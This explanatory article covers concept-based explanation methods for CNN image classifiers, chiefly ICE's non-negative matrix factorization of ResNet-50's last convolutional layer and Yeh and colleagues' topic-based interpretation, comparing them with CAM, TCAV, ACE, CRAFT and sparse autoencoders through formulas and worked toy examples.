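# Explaining CNN image classifiers with NMF components and topic models of the last convolutional layer

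## What the last convolutional layer holds and what concept explanations try to say

Invertible Concept-based Explanations (ICE) and topic-based interpretation are two methods for explaining how a convolutional neural network (CNN) classifies images. A CNN is a stack of layers that turns an image's pixels into scores for a fixed list of classes, such as "zebra" or "police van". Training adjusts millions of numbers in the network until the scores come out right on example images, but a person learns very little from reading those numbers. Both methods explain a trained network without changing it. They take the description of an image that the network computes just before the scores and break it into a few recurring patterns that a person might recognise as an animal's ear or a patch of grass.

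*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) proposed ICE. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) proposed the other method, which other people later named "topic-based interpretation".

### From an image to a logit

ResNet-50 is a convenient example because Zhang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on it. He, Zhang and colleagues designed it for ImageNet, a benchmark with 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes (*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, 2015). Researchers still use it for ordinary scientific work. For example, *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025) tried it on pictures of the Andromeda galaxy.

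The network takes in an image of 224 × 224 pixels. Each convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over its input and records how strongly each filter responds at every position. Each filter produces one grid of responses, called a channel. In ResNet-50, the grid shrinks from 112 × 112 positions after the first layer to 7 × 7 after the last, while the number of channels grows from 64 to 2,048. The last convolutional layer's output for an image is called its activation maps, or A. A can be viewed as 2,048 greyscale images of 7 × 7 pixels or as 49 lists of 2,048 numbers. The explanation methods mostly use the lists. Each list is called a position vector and is the network's description of the image as seen from one position in the grid.

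None of these numbers is negative, because the last operation before A is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces every negative value with zero. In a ResNet, every block of layers adds its input back to its output. He and colleagues put the ReLU after that addition, so the block's final output is also non-negative. ICE relies on this because its factorization only accepts non-negative numbers.

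What follows A is simple. Global average pooling (GAP) takes the mean of each channel over the 49 positions, which leaves one vector of 2,048 numbers for the whole image. A dense layer then holds, for each class, a vector w of 2,048 weights and a single number b, the bias, and computes the score of the class:

logit = GAP(A) · w + b

Finally, the softmax converts the 1,000 logits into probabilities that add up to one. Zhang and colleagues drop the softmax and explain the logit, so from A to the logit the network only averages, multiplies by fixed weights and adds. All the processing that is hard to explain happens earlier, and the position vectors contain its result.

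### How much of the image a position vector depends on

It is tempting to treat the position vector in the top left corner as a description of the top left corner of the photograph. That is only roughly right. The receptive field of a unit is the region of the input that can affect its value, and it grows with every layer. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derived a rule for its width, working backwards from one output unit:

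r(l − 1) = s(l) · r(l) + k(l) − s(l)

Here k is the width of the filter in layer l and s is its stride, the number of steps it moves at a time. Starting from a width of 1, two layers of 3 × 3 filters with stride 1 give widths of 3 and then 5. A third 3 × 3 layer, with stride 2, gives 11. For ResNet-50, the table in their software library lists 483 pixels, more than twice the width of the input image, so each of the 49 position vectors can in principle depend on almost the whole photograph. Positions in other networks depend on smaller areas. Yeh and colleagues match each position in the fifth convolutional stage of VGG-16, an older CNN, with a square of 164 × 164 pixels.

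In practice, each position depends on a smaller area than these widths suggest. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) showed that a pixel's influence falls off from the centre of the field roughly like a bell curve, so the pixels with a real effect fill only a fraction of the field. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025), on networks that reconstruct medical images, also notes that the theoretical width considerably overestimates the effective one. A position vector therefore mostly describes its own neighbourhood, with some unknown contribution from further away. When a 7 × 7 map laid over a photograph highlights an ear, the highlighted value may also partly reflect pixels outside the ear.

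### What a heatmap leaves out

Because everything after A is linear, one can swap the order of the last two steps: weight the channels first, at each position separately, and average afterwards. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used this to define class activation mapping (CAM). The value of the map for one class at position (x, y) is

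M(x, y) = Σ w(c) · A(x, y, c), summed over all channels c

and the mean of M over the grid, plus the bias, is exactly the logit. (Zhou and colleagues write the pooling as a sum and set the bias to zero, which changes the scale and nothing of substance.) Enlarged to the size of the photograph, M becomes a heatmap of the places that raised or lowered the score. On one picture of a domed building, the map for "dome" covers the round upper part and the map for "palace" the flat part below.

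The maps can locate objects. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of the network GoogLeNet on class labels alone and drew boxes around the hot regions. The localization error on a standard test was 37.1%, compared with 34.2% for AlexNet, an older network trained with full supervision for localization. They first had to adapt the networks. Some ended in several dense layers, which they replaced with GAP and a single dense layer, usually lowering accuracy by one or two percentage points. They also removed some late layers from GoogLeNet to get a 14 × 14 grid, because they found 7 × 7 too coarse.

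But M adds up 2,048 products at each position and keeps only the total. Suppose a network had just two channels, one responding to fur with weight 2 and one responding to grass with weight 1. Position vectors of (3, 0) and (0, 6) would both give a map value of 6. The heatmap would be equally bright at both positions, showing where the evidence is but not whether the network relied on fur or grass. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes the same criticism of pixel attributions in general, which cannot show whether the concept "human" or "glass" mattered to a prediction. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, a review of the field, adds that each heatmap concerns one image and gives no insight into how the network encodes information internally.

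People may not even learn the "where" from such heatmaps. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image. It varied how often the caption was wrong, then tested the networks on images without captions to learn whether each had relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty people looked at heatmaps and rated how much the picture and the caption had mattered. They picked the right one 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The heatmaps were computed from pixel-level gradients, so the result does not transfer directly to CAM. In *HIVE* (2021), a human study of several kinds of visual explanation, including heatmaps, participants found 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing,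 and concept explanations have no built-in protection against the same problem.

### Why not read the channels one by one

The formula for the logit already splits it into 2,048 terms, one per channel. Each term is the channel's mean multiplied by its weight. A list of these terms would explain the logit exactly, but it would be nearly useless unless someone could say what each channel responds to.

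A single filter can sometimes be matched to a concept that people can name. Network Dissection, a method described in the survey *FICNN* (Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas, 2023), compares the places where a filter responds with regions that people have outlined and labelled, and gives the filter the label that overlaps most. Two successors of that method suggest that filters and concepts often don't match one to one. Net2Vec represents one concept by a weighted sum of several filters, and Compositional Explanations describes one filter by a logical combination of several concepts, on the idea that a filter may detect more than one thing. Zhang and colleagues argue, without testing it, that a single channel in the last layer holds too little information to be meaningful. If they are right, the natural unit to look for is a direction in the space of channels, which is a particular mixture of many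 channels that rise and fall together.

### Concept vectors from labelled examples: TCAV

Kim and colleagues named such directions concept activation vectors (CAVs) and introduced a method for finding them. To get a CAV for "striped", an analyst collects some pictures of striped things and some random pictures, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations at a chosen layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets. The CAV is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary, pointing towards the striped side. In its original form, a CAV covers every position and channel in the layer, which at the end of ResNet-50 would mean 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 numbers. The directions in ICE and topic-based interpretation have only one number per channel and apply at any position.

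Testing with CAVs (TCAV) uses the vector to measure whether a concept matters to a class. For each image of a class such as zebra, it computes how the class's logit would change if the activations moved a tiny step along the CAV. The TCAV score is the fraction of images for which the logit would go up. A random set of pictures also yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. With 30 pictures per concept from a search engine, they found that "arms" mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. In the caption experiment, the TCAV scores closely followed what the networks had relied on, which the heatmaps had failed to show.

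The score keeps only the sign of the change. At the last convolutional layer of a network like ResNet-50, the logit is linear in A, so a step along a given CAV changes it by the same amount for every image. The score can therefore only be 0 or 1, and it isn't meaningful if the change is zero. The size of the change is the informative part at this layer. Zhang and colleagues chose the layer because that size is constant, which lets them give each direction one weight that holds for all images.

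### Concepts without labels: ACE

TCAV tests only the concepts an analyst chooses. If a network recognises basketball by the players' jerseys, an analyst who tests only "ball" and "hoop" will miss this. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduces ACE, an algorithm that finds concepts automatically. ACE takes about 50 images of one class and cuts each into segments at three resolutions (15, 50 and 80 segments per image) to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It enlarges each segment to the network's input size, runs it through the network, and uses k-means to group segments with similar activations. It then discards segments far from their cluster's centre, treats each remaining cluster as a concept, and ranks the concepts by TCAV score.

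ACE ranked jerseys above the ball for basketball images in the network Inception-V3. This ranking fits the training data, since 48 of the 50 basketball training images that Ghorbani and colleagues inspected contained a jersey. The clusters also made sense to people. Thirty participants had to spot the odd one out among six image segments, and they were right 99% of the time with ACE's clusters and 97% with concepts labelled by hand. When asked to name a cluster in one word, 56% of participants on average chose the most common word or a synonym. Removing the five top-ranked concepts from images made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly.

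ACE, however, gives the network inputs it does not receive in normal use, such as a wheel cut out of a photograph and stretched to fill the frame. Ghorbani and colleagues concede that their similarity measure works best for classifiers that tolerate changes of scale and proportion.

### What ICE and Yeh's method set out to repair

Zhang and colleagues had two main objections to ACE. First, it discards segments, which removes an unknown amount of information from the explanation. Second, a segment either belongs to a cluster or does not, and a list of clusters cannot be converted back into activations that the dense layer could turn into a logit. So there is no direct way to check whether the explanation alone would lead to the same prediction. (They also object that the weights of concepts vary from image to image, but choosing the last layer solves this.) ICE drops the segments and works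 on all the position vectors, which it approximates by non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) as sums of a few learned directions. These sums give approximate activation maps, which the rest of the network can process as usual.

Such a learned direction is a component. A concept is what a person takes the component to stand for, such as "ear". The algorithm finds the component, but a person has to look at example images to decide which concept it stands for, and the two may not match.

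Yeh and colleagues object that TCAV and ACE score concepts one at a time, so a set of ten concepts with high scores may still fall well short of accounting for the predictions. This is slightly unfair to ACE, since Ghorbani and colleagues did check afterwards how far the top few concepts sufficed for correct classification, though ACE's search for concepts does not aim at sufficiency. Yeh and colleagues instead learn a set of directions from which the network's predictions can be recovered, a property they call completeness.

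Yeh and colleagues speak of "concepts" throughout and mention topics only by analogy. They remark that their training objective resembles a topic model, a statistical method that infers themes from the words in a collection of texts and describes each text as a mixture of those themes. In *A Protocol for Evaluating Model Interpretation Methods From Visual Explanations*, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas (2023) used this analogy to name the method "Topic-based interpretation", and they kept the name in *FICNN*. Under this name, each component the method learns is a topic. *FICNN* also points out a practical difference from ICE: ICE learns separate components for each class, while all classes share the same topics.

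## How ICE factorizes the activation maps

ICE explains one class at a time. To explain "zebra", it runs zebra photographs through the network and stacks the position vectors of all their activation maps into a matrix V. Each row of V is one position in one photograph, and each column is one channel. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class, so with ResNet-50, V for a whole class has about 62,720 rows (1,280 images × 49 positions) and 2,048 columns.

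NMF then approximates V by the product of two much smaller matrices, S and P, neither of which may contain a negative number:

V = SP + U, with S ≥ 0 and P ≥ 0

Each row of P is a component, a list of 2,048 numbers that defines one mixture of channels. Each row of S holds the coefficients for one position, which are the amounts of each component there. U is the residual, the part of V that the components do not reproduce. The algorithm looks for the S and P that minimize the sum of U's squared entries.

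The user chooses k, the number of components. Zhang and colleagues tried values from 5 to 50 and used 10 in their study with human participants. At k = 10, S and P together have about 650,000 entries, compared with 128 million in V, so the fit can be good only if the components capture patterns that recur at many positions.

After this training step, ICE freezes P. For a new image, it takes each position vector a and looks for the non-negative coefficients s that best rebuild it from the frozen components:

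minimize ‖a − sP‖², with s ≥ 0

This is a non-negative least-squares problem, and ICE solves it for each of the 49 positions. Arranged in the grid, the coefficients form one 7 × 7 coefficient map per component. Multiplying the coefficients by P gives an approximation of the activation maps, called the reconstruction. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, describe the procedure as an autoencoder in which fitting the coefficients is the encoder and multiplying them by P is the decoder.

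### Solving for S and P

Finding the best S and P together is NP-hard in general, as Gillis (2014) notes in *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, so nobody knows a fast method that works for every matrix. But finding S with P held fixed is a convex problem, which means that any solution that no small change can improve is the best possible. The same is true of finding P with S held fixed. Almost all NMF algorithms therefore alternate between improving S and improving P until the error stops falling. The result depends on the starting values of S and P, and a better solution may exist even when no small change to both would reduce the error.

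Lee and Seung (2001), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, gave the best-known update rules. With Pᵀ standing for P with its rows and columns swapped, and with multiplication and division of whole matrices done entry by entry, they are

S ← S × (VPᵀ) / (SPPᵀ)

P ← P × (SᵀV) / (SᵀSP)

The fraction is greater than one where raising an entry would reduce the error and less than one where lowering it would. Since everything in the fraction is non-negative, no entry can become negative. For example, the position vector (2, 2, 2) is the sum of the components (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2), so the exact coefficients are 1 and 1. If the first guess is 2 and 1, the fractions are 6/11 and 6/7, so one step changes the coefficients to 1.09 and 0.86 and reduces the squared error from 5 to about 0.12.

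Lee and Seung proved that the error never rises under these rules, but their conclusion that the rules always lead to a locally best solution is slightly too strong. Gillis points out that an entry can get stuck at zero, even when raising it would reduce the error, because the rules change entries only by multiplying them. Zhang and colleagues built ICE with the Python library scikit-learn, whose default NMF solver is coordinate descent. This method adds to and subtracts from entries, so it can move them away from zero again.

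### Why non-negative factors tend to be parts

If one component mixed an ear with grass, another would have to cancel the grass wherever an ear appeared without it, but NMF cannot subtract. Separate components for ear and grass would therefore fit the data better, unless the two always appear together. This is the main reason to expect the components to resemble parts of a scene.

Gillis illustrates the effect with 2,429 small grey photographs of faces, each stored as a list of pixel values. Factorizing them into 49 components yields eyes, noses, moustaches and lips, and every face is a sum of some of these. The non-negativity rule also produces many exact zeros, because an entry has to stop at zero even when a negative value would reduce the error further. Components therefore tend to use only some of the channels, and a typical position contains only some of the components.

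Another of Gillis's examples, hyperspectral imaging, is closer to what ICE does. A hyperspectral camera records a hundred or more wavelengths at every pixel, and a pixel may cover several materials. If a pixel covers 30% grass and 70% road, its spectrum is approximately 0.3 times the spectrum of grass plus 0.7 times that of road. NMF can recover the materials and their shares from the mixed pixels.

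In a hyperspectral image, light from neighbouring surfaces does add up in this way. A CNN's position vector, however, comes from dozens of layers, most followed by a ReLU, so the vector for an ear in front of grass may not equal the vector for an ear plus the vector for grass. ICE assumes that it does. A large residual would count against this assumption, though a small one wouldn't prove it. Even for hyperspectral images, Gillis reports that plain NMF, which ICE uses, usually gives poor results without an added penalty that makes the coefficients sparser. ICE therefore tends to find parts but isn't guaranteed to, and in general several different factorizations can fit the same V equally well.

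### From components to the logit

The formula for the logit needs only the average position vector, GAP(A). Averaging is linear, so the average of SP + U is the average of S, multiplied by P, plus the average of U. Substituting this into the formula gives

logit = GAP(A) · w + b = GAP(S)Pw + GAP(U)w + b

The product Pw contains each component's weight, and GAP(S) contains each component's mean coefficient over the image. A component's contribution is its weight times its mean coefficient, and the contributions add up to the first term of the formula. The second term is what the components leave unexplained.

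A network with three channels and a 2 × 2 grid of positions is small enough to work through by hand. Let the components be (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2), and suppose a person who has looked at example images calls them "ear" and "grass". The class has weight vector w = (1, 0.5, −0.5) and bias b = 0.1.

| Position | Ear coefficient | Grass coefficient | Position vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 0 | (2, 1, 0) |
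| Top right | 0 | 1 | (0, 1, 2) |
| Bottom left | 1 | 1 | (2, 2, 2) |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |

The component weights are

ear: 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 + 0 × (−0.5) = 2.5

grass: 0 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 + 2 × (−0.5) = −0.5

The ear and grass components both have a mean coefficient of 0.5, so ear contributes 1.25 to the logit and grass contributes −0.25. Adding the bias gives 1.25 − 0.25 + 0.1 = 1.1. The network computes the same logit from the average position vector, (1, 1, 1), whose dot product with w is 1, plus the bias of 0.1.

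A class activation map of this image would have the values 2.5, −0.5, 2 and 0. The 2 at the bottom left looks like slightly weaker evidence for the class than the 2.5. ICE splits this 2 into 2.5 from ear and −0.5 from grass.

Here the grass component lowers the class's logit even though it came from the class's own images. This can happen because NMF picks components that reconstruct the activations well, without using w. Multiplying by w afterwards shows whether a component raises the logit, lowers it or barely changes it, so a component that appears in every photograph of a class can have a weight near zero.

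The weights depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Doubling a component and halving its coefficients leaves SP unchanged, so "ear" could also be (4, 2, 0). Its weight would then be 5, its mean coefficient 0.25 and its contribution still 1.25. Rescaling therefore doesn't affect comparisons of contributions, but weights are comparable only between components of similar length. Zhang and colleagues chose the components for their human study by weight, which assumes similar lengths.

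The coefficient for ear at a position depends on which other components are in the set, because components can overlap. Ear and grass, for example, share the middle channel. Projecting (2, 2, 2) onto ear alone gives 1.2, while the joint fit gives 1, because grass accounts for some of the shared activation. Zhang and colleagues describe the coefficients as the lengths of a position vector's projections onto the components, which would be right if the components were at right angles.

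### What the residual can hide

Unlike the toy image, real images don't fit their components perfectly. Suppose the position vector at the bottom left were (2.4, 1.2, 2.4). The best coefficients would still be 1 and 1, leaving a residual of (0.4, −0.8, 0.4). The contributions and the bias would still add up to 1.1, but the network's logit would be 1.05. The difference of −0.05 is the term GAP(U)w. ICE's contributions and the bias therefore add up exactly to the logit of the reconstruction, but the original logit also includes this term. Kůr and colleagues make the same distinction. The term is easy to compute for any image, so an explanation could list it next to the contributions.

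A small residual can still have a large effect on the logit. The one above has a squared length of 0.96 and shifts the logit by 0.05. With different components, a residual of the same length could point in the direction of w and shift the logit by 0.3. NMF does not distinguish between the two cases, because it only measures the size of the residual. *FACE* (2025) therefore modifies NMF to penalise both the reconstruction error and the KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the network's predictions from the original activations and from the reconstruction. This brings NMF closer to the completeness that Yeh and colleagues aim for.

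### PCA and k-means on the same vectors

Zhang and colleagues also ran ICE with two other methods of finding components, k-means, which is the clustering method that ACE uses, and principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for reducing many variables to a few. Both produce an approximation of the form SP, and *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) shows that the known methods of concept extraction all fit this form. The methods differ in what they allow S and P to contain. In k-means, each row of S has one 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the rows of P are the centres of the clusters. PCA first subtracts the average position vector, then allows numbers of either sign but requires the components to be at right angles to each other.

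Each position vector is a point in a space with one axis per channel. K-means replaces each point with the nearest of k fixed points. PCA replaces it with the nearest point on a flat surface through the average of the data. NMF replaces it with the nearest point in a cone, which contains every sum of k vectors scaled by non-negative numbers. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) defines such a cone for any set of components with non-negative coefficients, including those of concept bottleneck models, which are networks built to predict through concepts that people have labelled.

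The cone suits activations that have passed through a ReLU, because no channel responds at the origin. A point's direction from the origin therefore represents the kind of feature, and its distance represents the feature's strength. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a weak group and a strong group of points that lie in the same direction from the origin. K-means splits them into two concepts, while NMF needs only one component, with small coefficients for the weak group and large ones for the strong group.

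The toy image shows how NMF differs from PCA. Its four position vectors have the average (1, 1, 1), and PCA finds the directions (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, −1), which are ear plus grass and ear minus grass. These directions rebuild all four vectors without error, as NMF's components do, but neither represents an ear on its own. The positions with the highest scores in the first direction would show ears and grass together. The second direction has an ear at one end and grass at the other, so the positive areas of its heatmap would indicate ear and the negative areas would indicate grass.

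Subtracting the average causes another problem for PCA. Its coefficients average to zero over the data it was fitted on, so in the toy image both directions contribute nothing, and 1.0 of the logit of 1.1 comes from the average vector. When PCA is fitted to a whole class, its components explain how an image differs from the class average, but not why the average image of the class gets a high score, which is often what one wants to know.

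K-means does badly on the toy image for another reason. With two clusters, it has to group the position that contains both ear and grass with one of the two purer positions, and its lowest possible total squared error is 5. It would need four clusters to reproduce the four vectors.

According to *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, k-means gives extremely sparse coefficients, PCA gives dense ones, and NMF falls in between but reconstructs the activations less accurately than PCA. No method can achieve a lower squared error than PCA with the same number of directions, so NMF's non-negativity constraint always adds some error. NMF is also less stable when k, the number of directions, changes. When k goes from ten to eleven, PCA keeps the first ten directions and adds one, whereas NMF has to be refitted and may change all of them.

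### Two forerunners from 2018

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) applied NMF to CNN activations before ICE did. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, they built interactive displays of the network GoogLeNet and used NMF to reduce hundreds of channels to a handful of groups. They reported, from experience and without a formal test, that these groups represented the activations less efficiently than unconstrained ones but seemed more independent and more meaningful. They fitted new groups for every image and thought that reusing them on another image would not be effective. ICE relies on such reuse being effective, at least for images of the same class.

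Olah and colleagues also observed that the choice of which matrix to factorize should depend on the question. Factorizing the activations shows what a network detected. To show what caused its output, they suggested factorizing the attributions, which estimate each activation's effect on the output. ICE factorizes the activations and accounts for the effect on the output later, through w.

Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, stacked the position vectors of several images into one matrix, as ICE does, and applied NMF. Because the images share components, one can follow the same component from image to image. In photographs of a gymnast, the single component at k = 1 covered most of her body. With k = 2, the components separated her midsection from her limbs, with k = 3 they separated her arms from her legs, and with k = 4 the fourth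 component covered the beam. Each factorization describes the scene reasonably at a different level of detail, so k partly determines what counts as a concept.

Deep Feature Factorization (DFF) used the same factorization before ICE, although Zhang and colleagues cite only Olah and colleagues for it. DFF does not connect its components to any class score, because Collins and colleagues wanted to locate things for which the network has no class. Their components picked out pyramids and the Taj Mahal in a network that had learned neither as a class. ICE adds three things: it keeps the components fixed for new images, gives each component a weight, and uses the reconstruction to check the explanation against the network.

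### Earlier layers and CRAFT

The component weights are constants because only GAP and one dense layer follow the activation maps. At an earlier layer, the path to the logit passes through further ReLUs, and the effect of a component depends on which of them are active. Zhang and colleagues then fall back on an average, borrowed from TCAV. They move each position vector a tiny step forwards and a tiny step backwards along the component p, measure the slope of the logit, and take the mean over all positions and images:

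weight = mean of [logit(a + εp) − logit(a − εp)] / 2ε

An average like this may be wrong for every image. Suppose the logit is max(0, s − 1), where s is the component's coefficient. The slope is 0 for an image with s = 0.5 and 1 for an image with s = 3, so the average weight is 0.5. This gives contributions of 0.25 and 1.5, while the actual logits are 0 and 2. The same problem occurs at the last convolutional layer if several dense layers follow it, as in VGG-16.

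Concepts that were distinct in earlier layers may have merged by the last layer, according to *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022). The network's last step has to separate the classes with a linear function, so the activations of images from the same class have moved close together by that point. CRAFT, a variant of the NMF approach, can go back to earlier layers to separate the merged concepts.

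CRAFT begins with the images that the network assigns to a class, whether or not the assignment is correct. This is a sensible change from ICE, which collects images by their label and so may miss whatever leads the network to classify other images as shovels. CRAFT then takes random crops of the images, enlarges them to the network's input size and averages the activations of each crop into one vector. NMF factorizes these vectors, and non-negative least squares gives the coefficients for new images, as in ICE. If a component is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for it and factorizes their activations at an earlier layer into sub-concepts.

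The advantage of crops is that a crop's vector depends only on pixels inside the crop, while a position vector in ICE can depend on almost the whole photograph. The disadvantage is that the network receives enlarged fragments, as it does in ACE. Fel and colleagues argue that crops are a fairly normal input for modern networks because they are trained on them.

They also criticise ICE for tying concepts to locations, so that grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom would count as different concepts, but the algorithm gives little reason to expect this. V does not record where each row came from, and shuffling the rows would not affect the result, as Collins and colleagues note of their identical matrix. Two equal position vectors get equal coefficients wherever they are. Grass could split into two components only if the network's channels responded differently to it at the top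 and at the bottom, and the split would then reflect a real property of the network.

At earlier layers, where constant weights don't exist, CRAFT measures importance with Sobol indices from sensitivity analysis. It multiplies the coefficients by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, runs the rest of the network and records how much the output varies. A component's total Sobol index is the share of this variance that involves the component, alone or in interaction with others. At ICE's layer there are no interactions, and the index is the component's squared contribution divided by the sum of all squared contributions. For the toy image, the index is 96% for ear and 4% for grass. The index has no sign, so it doesn't show that grass lowered the score.

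### When activations can be negative

ICE cannot run on every network, because NMF requires V to be non-negative. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls classical NMF unsuitable for neural network activations for this reason. This is true of transformers, the type of network behind most current language models and many image models, but not of ResNet-50, whose last block ends in a ReLU. One could make the activations non-negative first, but the survey warns that this may distort their structure.

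The usual substitute is semi-NMF, which keeps the coefficients non-negative but allows negative numbers in the components. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) uses NMF for ResNets and semi-NMF for vision transformers, and fits new data by non-negative least squares in both cases. For models that combine images and text, *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) adds a penalty on the size of the coefficients, on the grounds that each input should contain only a few concepts.

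ICE's derivation of the logit still holds when components can have negative entries. It relies on averaging and multiplication, which work for numbers of any sign, so the component weights are still Pw wherever GAP and one dense layer follow. The argument that components represent parts becomes weaker. A component can still only be present or absent, but two present components can now cancel each other in some channels, which non-negative components never do.

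*Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) applies semi-NMF to language models and finds that related features reuse the same combinations of neurons. Barez and colleagues judge the results competitive with sparse autoencoders in small evaluations, but add that systematic large-scale comparisons are still scarce.

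A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns to copy activation vectors by way of a long list of coefficients, most of them zero. In its basic form, it computes the coefficients of a vector a in one step and rebuilds the vector in another:

s = ReLU(aE + c)

a ≈ sD + m

Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the constant vectors c and m to keep both the copying error and a penalty on the coefficients low. The penalty pushes most coefficients to zero. The rows of D are the components and may contain negative numbers, so an SAE works on any activations. An SAE typically has more components than there are channels, often many times more, whereas ICE reduces 2,048 channels to about ten components. An SAE is also faster on new inputs because it only multiplies by E, while ICE solves a least-squares problem for each position.

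According to Barez and colleagues, SAEs suit open-ended searches for features but are sensitive to their training settings. Both SAEs and ICE are also limited because, in their standard form, they learn to reconstruct activations without accounting for which parts the classifier uses.

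## How topic-based interpretation learns concepts from the predictions

Topic-based interpretation only has to recover the network's predictions, so it can ignore anything in the activation maps that does not help with classification. Unlike ICE, the method of Yeh and colleagues uses the classification to shape the topics during training.

The method splits the network in two at a chosen layer. If the split is at the last convolutional layer, the first part produces the activation maps, and the second part, called the head, consists of GAP, the dense layer and the softmax. Both parts stay frozen. The method learns only the topics and an extra network, g, which converts topic scores back into activation maps that the head can process.

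### From position vectors to topic scores

A topic is a vector with one number per channel and a length of 1. The user chooses the number of topics, m. For each position vector, the method computes m scores in four steps:

1. Divide the position vector by its length, so that only its direction remains.
2. Take the inner product of the result with each topic. Both vectors have length 1, so the product is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
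3. Replace every product below a threshold β with zero. Yeh and colleagues reason that a low product only shows that the position is not close to the topic, so differences between low products mean nothing.
4. Divide the m remaining numbers by their joint length, so that their squares add up to 1.

The scores from all positions go into g, which returns a complete set of activation maps, and the head converts these into class probabilities.

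The toy image used to explain ICE had the components (2, 1, 0) for ear and (0, 1, 2) for grass. Scaling them to length 1 gives the topics (0.894, 0.447, 0) and (0, 0.447, 0.894). The table below shows the scores for the top left and bottom left positions with β = 0.3. Its last row is for a position vector ten times as long as the one at the top left.

| Position vector | Products with ear and grass | After the threshold | Topic scores | ICE coefficients |
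|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left: (2, 1, 0) | 1 and 0.2 | 1 and 0 | (1, 0) | 1 and 0 |
| Bottom left: (2, 2, 2) | 0.775 and 0.775 | 0.775 and 0.775 | (0.707, 0.707) | 1 and 1 |
| Ten times top left: (20, 10, 0) | 1 and 0.2 | 1 and 0 | (1, 0) | 10 and 0 |

The top left position contains no grass, so its product of 0.2 with the grass topic comes only from the channel that the two topics share. The threshold removes this overlap, but less precisely than ICE's joint fit does. If the top left position also contained a tenth of a unit of grass, its vector would be (2, 1.1, 0.2) and its product with the grass topic would be 0.29. The threshold would remove this grass as well, while ICE would give it a coefficient of 0.1.

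The last row of the table shows a larger difference, which is that the scores record the mixture of topics at a position but discard the strength of the activation, which ICE keeps. The network uses this strength in its predictions. Suppose a second class has the same bias as the first and the weight vector (−0.5, 0.5, 1), so that grass counts toward it as much as ear counts toward the first class. The network assigns an image with a strong ear at one position and weak grass at another to the first class, and an image with a weak ear and strong grass to the second. Both images have the same topic scores, so g receives the same input for both and at least one of the recovered predictions must be wrong.

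How often this matters depends on the network. If all positions become stronger by the same factor, the network's confidence is mainly what changes, and the ranking of the classes stays roughly the same. Only differences in strength between positions, as in the example, can easily change the predicted class.

### The completeness score

Yeh and colleagues measure how much of the network's accuracy survives the detour through the topic scores. On images held out from training, the completeness score η is

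η = (accuracy from the topic scores − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the network − accuracy of guessing)

The accuracy from the topic scores is defined for the best possible g, but in practice it is measured with the best g that training finds. If a network with 50 classes is right 90% of the time and the recovered predictions are right 85% of the time, then η = (0.85 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.94. One can compute η for any set of directions, including those from PCA or k-means.

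In the simplest case, the score has a closed formula. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) considers one concept that is either present or absent and a network that answers yes or no, coded as +1 and −1. It proves that the best accuracy from the concept is

½ + ½ · Σ |average answer given the concept's state| · (share of images in that state)

Suppose that half the images show grass and that the network predicts yes for 90% of these and for 30% of the others. With yes counted as 1 and no as −1, the average predictions are 0.8 and −0.4, and the formula gives a completeness of 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.8. This is the accuracy of someone who guesses the network's prediction by saying yes whenever there is grass and no otherwise. The formula uses absolute values, so a concept that always leads to a prediction of no would score as well as one that always leads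 to yes.

Yeh and colleagues use a different example to argue for scoring concepts as a set. Each of m features is present in half of the images, independently of the others, and the network outputs 1 if an odd number of features are present and 0 otherwise (the XOR of all m features). With m = 3, if the first feature is present and the second is absent, the output still depends on the third. It is 1 if the third is absent and 0 if it is present. Knowing any two features therefore gives an accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing, so η = 0, whereas knowing all three gives η = 1.

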